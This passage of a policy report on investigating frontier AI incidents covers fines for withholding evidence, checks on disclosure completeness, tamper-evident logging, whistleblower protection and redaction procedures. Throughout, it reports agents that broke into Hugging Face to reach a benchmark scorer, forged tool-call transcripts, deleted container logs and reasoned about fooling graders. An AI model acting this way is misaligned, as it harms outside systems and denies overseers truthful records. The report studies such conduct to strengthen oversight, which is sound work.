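| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation: up to $2 million a day | $60 million | $180 million | $730 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of the emergency rules: up to $20 million a day | $600 million | $1.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
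| EU AI Act: up to 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |

Now suppose that an honest answer would lead officials to hold back a new model for 90 days, and that the model would bring in 30% of the company's sales. The company would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue. If running the model costs half of that, refusing to answer for 90 days would be worth about $740 million, or $8.2 million a day. A fine of $2 million a day would not deter this company, but one of $20 million would. The EU's maximum would be too small to deter it even if the company were certain to pay. These figures are illustrative, and the loss would be smaller because some customers would wait for the model. A refusal would also damage the company's reputation and might persuade officials that it had something serious to hide.

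It is also unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company for ignoring a subpoena. The bill punishes violations of "this section", which lets the secretary issue subpoenas but doesn't expressly require companies to comply. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest penalties are for other offences. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes fines of up to $10 million a day for companies that defy an order restricting a dangerous model, and criminal charges if the violation is wilful.

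The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Energy Department would enforce, takes a more promising approach. The Senate bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for failing to comply with requests for information, and bar it from deploying an advanced model until it complied. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but the AI Now Institute writes that existing penalties often amount to "little more than a budget line" for big technology firms. The institute's view seems closer to the truth, because $1 million a day would be less than 2% of turnover for the company in the example. The ban on deployment is the greater threat, as it would cost the company $8.2 million for every day it refused. The ban would not work for a model that the developer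 uses only internally, unless the law restricted internal use too.

Courts can achieve something similar with fines that grow. If Twitter had held out for 15 days, its doubling fine would have reached $1.6 billion. An appeals court probably wouldn't let a fine grow like that for long, but a company can't treat a growing fine as a predictable expense. Congress could set a starting rate and a rate of increase, and require a judge's approval above a certain total.

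Personal liability affects executives who would not notice a fine on the company. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager responsible for answering its questions, and that manager can face prosecution if the company doesn't answer. The AI Now Institute reports that the US Food and Drug Administration can bar people from the drug industry, sometimes permanently, for misconduct such as falsifying records. Such penalties should be limited to people who knowingly hide or destroy evidence. Otherwise companies will make a junior compliance officer with no power over the engineers responsible for answering the regulator.

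The body could also assume the worst about missing evidence, as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. If a developer refused to produce its tests of how well it isolates its agents, a regulator could treat the isolation as inadequate until the company showed otherwise. The developer would then gain nothing by waiting. The law would have to exempt documents a court has found to be privileged and records the company lost innocently. Adverse inference works better for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release than for an accident investigator. Assuming the worst about OpenAI's missing messages would not have shown how the agents first found each other.

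## Checking that the disclosure is complete and true

A developer can comply with a demand and still hand over misleading records. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, but its own agents had faked parts of some of them. Investigators therefore need checks that don't depend on the developer's honesty or its knowledge of its own systems.

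### Four ways records can fail

A disclosure can be incomplete because some records were never created. In February 2026 customers told OpenAI that entries were missing from the audit logs of its API Platform, which businesses use to build on its models. OpenAI (2026) explained on its status page that engineers had moved part of the platform to a new service without a setting that the logs needed. A separate fault had disrupted monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. Investigators can look for such gaps by comparing a log with other records of activity. For example, they might find that a log has no entries for a night when the machines it covers were busy.

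Other records existed until a person or a program deleted them. Deletion often leaves traces in the records that remain. Wijk and colleagues found that a script had posted a message on the agents' board about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent responsible ended, so the transcript had probably been cut short. Another agent wrote in its reasoning text that it could see its own messages but did not remember sending them. A container reset had wiped its memory and that part of its transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

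Good security measures can also delete evidence. OpenAI reports that after the attack it reimaged the compromised machines, which means wiping them and reinstalling their software. Reimaging removes an intruder, but it also destroys evidence unless someone copies the disks first.

A company may also select genuine records that make it look good. Reading them more closely will not reveal the selection, so investigators have to compare them with evidence the company did not use to choose them. Wijk and colleagues did this when they traced random messages back to their authors. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its incomplete first set to make itself look good, but the same test would have caught a company that did.

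Finally, a record can be false. Investigators usually discover this when two records of the same event conflict, for example when a transcript contains a command that the receiving machine never logged.

### Transcripts that the agents falsified

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. A tool call is an instruction an agent gives to software, and the transcript should show both the instruction and the result. In each of the 96, at least one entry misstated what the agent had run or what came back. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST".

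All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and obvious to anyone who looked at the right line, though that line was harder to find. Their first automated search for deception missed the falsification, and they learned of it only on their third visit. The later search that produced the figure of 96 also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. A good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript, but they would then have expected to find some forgeries of middling quality too, and they found none.

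The agents tried to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. They didn't try to falsify their reasoning text either, apparently on the assumption that the scorer would ignore it. As a result, an agent often described the forgery in the same file that contained it. Investigators can't count on finding such descriptions, because a model that learns that people read its reasoning may stop writing them.

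An honest company can therefore hand over false evidence. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction. That statement could be true even if some of the transcripts were wrong. A penalty for false answers does little to prevent this, because it mainly deters people who know, or should know, that an answer is false. Since August, though, every developer has had reason to know that its agents might tamper with transcripts, so one that hands them over without checking for tampering could fairly be called careless.

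An investigating body could also resolve the apparent conflict between the two reports on this point by demanding the logs available to OpenAI's graders and monitors for the 96 runs and comparing them with the transcripts. If the same false entries appear in both, the tampering reached those logs, contrary to OpenAI's report. If the logs show what the agents actually ran, OpenAI has a more accurate record of the incident than the one it gave the investigators.

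### Logs that are hard to change

Developers have to set up reliable logs before an incident, so a law should specify what they must record, where they must store it and for how long.

In July, many of the agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different system had recorded them. But that system could still record a false result if an agent tampered with the result before it arrived. Developers should therefore also keep a log on the systems that the agents connect to, such as the test's target machine or the package service, and store it where the agents cannot reach it.

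A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. For each entry, the system calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer could recalculate the hashes to hide the change, so it should send the latest one to an outsider every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the contents, but can later tell whether anyone has rewritten the log. If the system also writes an entry every minute when nothing is happening, a failure like the one in February will show up as a gap.

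The chain protects an entry only from the moment the system writes it, so a false result that enters the log will stay there. The method also can't stop anyone from deleting the log, although it makes the deletion hard to deny.

A year would be a safer minimum than 60 days for keeping records of the most capable agents. According to OpenAI's account, the earliest attempt to break into the package service took place on 8 May, 73 days before the company found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 60 days, it would have lost the records of that attempt and of the first messages between agents a few days later. When OpenAI looked for other Australian cases after the Medicare breach, it went back about eleven months.

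Existing retention duties are much narrower. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be kept for at least six months. Neither rule requires a developer to keep the transcripts of an internal test.

### Records from victims and suppliers

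Outsiders' records are valuable because the developer did not make them and usually can't edit them. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion itself and had already concluded that an AI agent system was behind it. It later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it did this.

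The most useful logs came from a computing environment that another provider's customer had set up. The agents had broken into it and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this environment while fighting off the attack, then matched them with its own platform's logs. It also used AI models with public weights to decipher most of the files the agents had encrypted.

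These records later helped identify the attacker. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service and the account that held the files. An investigating body with both companies' logs could have made this match without relying on either company to volunteer the information.

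Victims' records are less useful for explaining an attack. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions, whereas the reasoning text pointed mainly to the scorer. Its timeline also describes "the agent", but the transcripts show about 700 agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI had to be the one to identify its own models as the attacker.

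Accurate records can seem to conflict when they use different time zones. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 on 9 July in Coordinated Universal Time, when it was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco. Investigators should convert every log to the same time zone before concluding that anyone left out a day.

Cloud providers' records can show when a developer's rented machines were running, how much data left them and where it went. The body should be able to demand these records directly from the providers, because a developer that collected them on the body's behalf could filter them. It should also be able to order providers to preserve records, since they delete old logs too. If a company runs its own data centres, as Google does, investigators would have no outside provider to ask and would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as electricity use.

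### How many records to check

Suppose a cloud provider's records show that a developer ran 100,000 agents in a month, and the developer says it has handed over a transcript for every run. Nobody can check them all by hand, so investigators pick 300 runs at random and look for each transcript.

If 1% of the transcripts are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that all 300 checks find nothing wrong is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the investigators have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If only 0.1% are missing, 300 checks will probably find none, and the investigators would need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

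| Share missing | Missing transcripts | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |

Random checks are good at exposing a careless or heavily trimmed set, such as OpenAI's first selection, but 300 of them would have only a 0.3% chance of catching the one run a company most wants to hide. Investigators should also check suspicious runs, such as those that stopped abruptly, used unusual amounts of computing power or took place during a security alert.

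Investigators could use Hugging Face's timeline to check whether OpenAI's transcripts are complete. They could pick 300 of the timeline's 17,600 actions and look for each in the transcripts. They should search again before calling any action missing, because a first search can overlook records, as the investigators' first search did in August.

All of this depends on the list coming from someone other than the developer. If the developer leaves 1,000 runs out of both the list and the transcripts, every run on the list will have a transcript. The investigators' chance of finding an omission then drops from 95% to zero, even if they check all 99,000 listed runs.

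An honest developer can still make an incomplete disclosure. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. The company later found another little-used version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. If OpenAI had written a list of running models in good faith on 24 July, it would probably have omitted that version.

The agents' message board was a better source than a list written by OpenAI, because the agents had created it for their own purposes. But OpenAI supplied the copy of the board and chose the final set of transcripts by searching for mentions of it. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably have been missing from both the board and the transcripts.

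### Testing the right model in the right conditions

Investigators can rerun a model to check whether the developer's account of its behaviour is plausible, provided that they have the same model. The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues showed that a switched answer can be hard to notice from outside. The simplest protection is to record a hash of the model's weights in a tamper-evident log at the start of every run. Investigators can then hash the weights they receive and compare the result with the log.

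If nobody recorded a hash, investigators can feed the model the inputs from an old transcript and measure the probability it assigns to the text that followed. The model that wrote the text should generally assign it a higher probability than other models do. This is weaker evidence than a matching hash, because two versions saved a day apart during training may give nearly the same result, and even the right model can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware.

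The test conditions matter just as much. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget. It also found that, of the 898 tasks, the 198 that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. A developer could rerun the right model on solvable tasks, with a small reasoning budget and the instructions from its public product, and truthfully report that hardly any agents misbehaved. Investigators therefore need the original settings and tasks, and should choose any variations themselves.

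A model may also behave well in a test because it knows that someone is grading it, which makes the result a poor guide to what it will do in real use. The July incident is evidence that agents can take grading into account. They knew which benchmark they were facing and used its published paper to work out how the scorer might judge them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent analyse 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

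These agents broke the rules under test and then looked for ways to appear to have followed them, which could mislead a grader as badly as behaving well only when tested. They were also reacting to a check that did not exist, so a developer that knows how its test works may still misjudge how a model will respond to it. The incident does not show how the agents would have behaved if they had thought nobody was grading them.

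Investigators could run the same task in versions that look more and less like a test and compare the results. They could also search the model's reasoning text for remarks about graders, although a model can detect a test without this showing in the text. With white-box access, they could try to suppress the internal signals linked to being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The best comparison is probably with transcripts of ordinary internal work, which are likely to contain fewer cues that the model is being tested. Investigators therefore have good reason to demand existing logs even when a developer offers to run new tests.

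### Sworn statements and whistleblowers

An investigating body should require someone at the company to swear that the disclosure is complete. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. In an AI inquiry, the person in charge of each log system should certify which searches they ran, what they left out, which gaps they know about and how they checked for falsified entries. An executive should then certify that the company has withheld nothing else. A promise that the records are complete "to the best of our knowledge" would be worth much less, because the signatory could avoid learning about gaps by not asking.

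If a run doesn't appear in the developer's list, the developer's transcripts or any outside records, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. The body should treat a tip as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, since employees can be mistaken or bear grudges. A tip that names a model or a log system is especially useful because investigators can check it.

American protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a violation of that law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's general labour law covers employees in any job, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026.

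Congress has passed no law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, lists no progress since then. Obernolte's House version is also still in committee, so both bills will almost certainly lapse on 3 January.

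The bill would protect people who report AI security problems or violations of the law, or who help investigate them. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. They could get their job back with double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judge that the bill already has most of what a strong law needs, but has some gaps. It might not protect evaluators who test frontier models under contract, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. These gaps matter for checking disclosure because an outside evaluator may be the first to notice that a company supplied the wrong model, and an employee may know that a summary filed under SB 53 is false.

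Other bills have not filled these gaps. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such protection. A separate House package of more than 20 proposals would support AI whistleblowers, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it too is waiting in committee.

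A formal demand can strengthen the legal protection of employees who report wrongdoing. A company may ordinarily be allowed to delete an embarrassing transcript, but destroying it to obstruct an investigation is usually a crime. A California engineer who reported the destruction to the authorities would be reporting a suspected violation of the law, and the state's labour law protects employees who do so, whatever their job. An outside evaluator who reported the same thing might not be protected, because that law covers employees.

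## Protecting what is disclosed and deciding what is published

An investigating body that gets a developer's records will hold material that criminals, foreign governments and rival companies would want. It must keep this material safe and still tell the public what it found, and the developer will often want parts of the report removed.

### What could do harm if it leaked

A theft of model weights would probably do the most damage, because the thief could run the model without safeguards and nobody could take it back. Biological findings, such as the exact steps at which a model helped with a dangerous experiment, also stay dangerous indefinitely, but an attack method loses much of its value once the affected companies fix the weakness. Transcripts can contain many such methods, as the ones from July did, so the records investigators most need are also risky to store.

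Exposing user conversations could hurt people who have nothing to do with the inquiry, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Trade secrets are mostly of interest to rivals. Staff names also need protection, because an engineer who dismissed an alert could face threats, and one who reported a manager could lose their job.

| Material | Main safeguards | When to delete or release it |
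|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Inspection on an isolated machine at the developer's premises | The body never takes a copy |
| Attack methods | Secure room, a few vetted specialists | Release once the affected companies have fixed the weakness |
| Biological findings | Secure room, specialists with security clearance | Delete the details when the inquiry and any court case end |
| User conversations | Searches that return counts or short extracts without names | Delete extracts once investigators have checked them |
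| Trade secrets | Access logs, a temporary ban on joining a rival, criminal penalties | Delete when the inquiry and any court case end |
| Staff identities | Code names, with the list of real names stored separately | Delete the list when the time limit for retaliation claims has passed |

Few investigators need to see everything. Gomez and colleagues suggest that generalist auditors read policies and governance documents on the developer's ordinary systems, while technical specialists examine weights and incident forensics in a secure room. The computers there would have no outside connection, and users could not copy text, plug in a drive or capture the screen. Specialists would have to view the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for weights, in person, in a room built for classified material at the developer's headquarters.

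Gomez and colleagues also propose logging everything the specialists do, which would help to trace a leak. But a developer that could read the log would learn what the investigators suspect. So the body's own security officer should hold the log, and the developer should see entries only if there is evidence of a leak.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams that will assess it. A public body should instead vet investigators itself, and should do so before any incident because background checks can take months. The developer could object to an investigator who had just left a competitor, for example, but should not have a veto.

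Limiting the speed of a connection protects weights much better than text. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. If the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts averaged two million tokens of about four characters each, they would take up about 10 gigabytes. A thief could copy them over the same connection in under three hours, or carry them out on a memory stick.

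Criminal penalties give staff another reason to be careful. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. The maximum for leaking tax returns is five years in prison. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the tax authorities, received the maximum in 2024 for leaking the returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, but by then newspapers had published much of what he took. An AI law should set penalties closer to those for leaking tax returns. It should cover contractors and borrowed engineers, and exempt people who report the body's own misconduct to Congress or an inspector general.

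Other agencies will ask for the material, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. The body should log every transfer and require the recipient to apply the same protections. It should not give user conversations to the police or immigration authorities without a warrant, because otherwise an inquiry into an AI company could become a way to search millions of people's private messages.

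The EU AI Act requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce, such as one year after the final report unless a court case is pending. The body should keep its index of the records and their hashes so that it can check whether the developer's originals have changed if someone later challenges the report.

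### Copies or inspection in place?

A body that has its own copies can work at any hour, use its own software, bring in another expert without the developer's permission, and return to a file months later when a witness contradicts it. The Hugging Face investigators ran out of time on OpenAI's premises. With copies, they could have continued in their own offices.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and that one measure under discussion is to have company employees observe them. This could prevent theft, but the observers would see which files the evaluators opened and which questions they kept returning to. Employees would also have little chance to tell the evaluators something in confidence.

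The argument against letting governments keep copies is that their systems can be hacked too. In 2016 hackers took unpublished earnings results from the SEC's system for company filings, and traders used them to make more than $4 million, according to the SEC. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stored chemical plants' security plans, but CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything.

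A new AI body would probably be easier to break into than a frontier developer. The US government's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An organisation of that size could not expect to stop a foreign intelligence service from obtaining a model's weights, and after the summer's break-ins it would also have to defend against AI agents.

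The body should copy transcripts, alert logs, staff messages and approvals, because it will need to search them repeatedly and compare them with other companies' records. It should store the copies on machines with no internet connection and leave out user conversations unless they are essential. Weights, checkpoints and training data should stay at the developer's premises, on a machine to which the body controls access. Investigators can record hashes of what they examine there.

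Inspection in place is practical only if investigators can bring their tools into the secure room, including an AI model to help them search the training data. Another developer's model with public weights would work, because investigators could install it on the isolated machine without sending anything to that developer.

### The fight over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. They feared that evaluators working inside the companies would take proprietary information to rivals.

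Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic had already chosen Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not settled how Faculty would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it could approve the first reports from the arrangement that Amodei promoted as independent.

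OpenAI redacts confidential passages from evaluators' reports but says it does not seek approval over whole reports. It lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This arrangement is better than a veto, but it does not specify who decides whether a redaction is major, and readers who learn of one still do not know what kind of information is missing.

In a public letter in September, the evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one tells them so.

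The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, and some of the other measures under discussion would address it without changing the text of a report. One would stop an evaluator from working inside two developers at the same time. That would be difficult in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists, but an evaluation firm could assign different people to each company.

The harder cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a competitor could learn from the details of how OpenAI trained its research model, but without them outsiders cannot judge why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI removed some of these details from the Hugging Face report, as its agreement with the investigators allowed.

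More such disputes are likely soon. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. It mentions no agreement on what those auditors may publish.

### A review framework the public cannot read

Governments can be as secretive as companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. They finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to selected companies three days later, but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the companies had sent edits to a draft but could not scan or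 photograph the final version.

Most of what is known about Washington's framework for reviewing AI models comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials from several agencies will run the review. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a source told Nolan that neither term is clearly defined. Models with public weights seem to be excluded. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's staff would have limited access to it. These protections are sensible, and an investigating body could copy them if it had access to the framework's text.

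CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government does not have to publish the results of a review, and that neither the government nor the company has to reveal that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The public therefore has OpenAI's word, but cannot tell whether officials tested Astra thoroughly, found a serious problem or asked for any changes.

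Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under freedom of information law on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

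Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal, which came in a letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberation, legal privilege |
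| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. Some of them may well be justified. For example, the government says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a company could fairly object to the publication of its customers' names.

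The best argument for secrecy is that a published framework would show attackers what the government checks and what it misses. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* makes this argument but responds that the government could publish who conducts a review and on what timetable without publishing the tests. The White House has similarly argued that tests related to national security may contain classified information. But a spokesperson also said that the White House would not share details with everybody merely because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That reason is much weaker, since it would justify withholding almost anything.

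A second argument is that developers could train their models to pass tests they know about. This is a good reason to hide the test questions from developers, but it does not explain why developers may read the framework and the public may not.

Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. Semafor reported concerns that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. More than two dozen groups, from the consumer advocates Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to the White House asking it to publish its AI framework. They warned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers and erode public trust (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

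The government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. If the centre still published its test results, outsiders could check them for signs of softening.

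### A workable procedure for redactions

Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion column, proposes a fair division of labour. Companies could correct errors, supply more evidence and point out security risks, evaluators would control their conclusions, and an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. An investigating body could turn this into a procedure with deadlines:

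1. The body sends the developer a draft. The developer has 14 days to correct facts, add evidence and mark passages it wants removed.
2. For each passage, the developer chooses a ground from a fixed list and explains what harm publication would cause.
3. Within a week, the investigators accept the cut, offer a summary instead or refuse.
4. A reviewer who works for neither side decides the remaining disputes within ten days.
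5. The body publishes the report, the developer's response and a count of what it removed.

This would take about a month. If the developer missed the first deadline, the body would make its own cuts and publish. Investigators should give urgent warnings without waiting for this procedure. If they find that agents have stolen a company's passwords, for example, they should tell that company the same day.

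The fixed list of grounds for redaction should include dangerous technical detail, unfixed weaknesses, personal information, trade secrets and legal privilege. Embarrassment, a falling share price and disagreement with the conclusions should not count. Redactions for unfixed weaknesses should expire after about 90 days, a common disclosure deadline among security researchers, unless the reviewer extends them.

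If information is a trade secret, the reviewer should ask whether readers need it to judge the risk. If they do, the report should include a summary that reveals as little of the secret as possible. For example, a developer could keep its formula for scoring agents secret, but the public should learn that the formula rewarded agents for getting round restrictions.

Freedom of information law offers a model for the written reasons. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for an index of the grounds for withholding each document or passage, which US courts have required since *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973. Where an agency could not separate secret from harmless material, the group asked what proportion of the document was secret and how the secret material was spread through the text. The White House's response shows why a body should give reasons passage by passage. Its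 index lists grounds for withholding the seven-page framework as a whole, so a reader cannot tell whether they apply to every paragraph or only a few.

The reviewer could be a retired judge with a technical adviser. Neither should have worked for a developer recently, and the body should appoint them for a fixed term before it knows which companies it will investigate. A developer could still ask a court to protect a passage, but the request should delay publication of only that passage.

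The public count might look like this for an imaginary report:

| Ground | Cuts requested | Accepted | Replaced by a summary | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfixed weakness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Personal information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade secret | 18 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| No valid ground | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Readers could see that this developer had overused the trade secret ground, and companies that expected such a table might ask for less to be removed. The body should also publish the number of words removed, because one cut could cover a sentence or a whole chapter. Even a small cut can hide the most important fact in a report, so the reviewer, who has read both versions, should state whether the public version gives a fair account of the findings.

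The same rules should apply when the government itself asks to withhold a passage. An inquiry may find that a regulator ignored a warning or that an official review passed a dangerous model, and the agency would have an obvious reason to call that passage sensitive. A reviewer cannot declassify a document over the president's objection, but Congress could require an unclassified summary of every classified finding and give the full report to the committees that oversee the agency.
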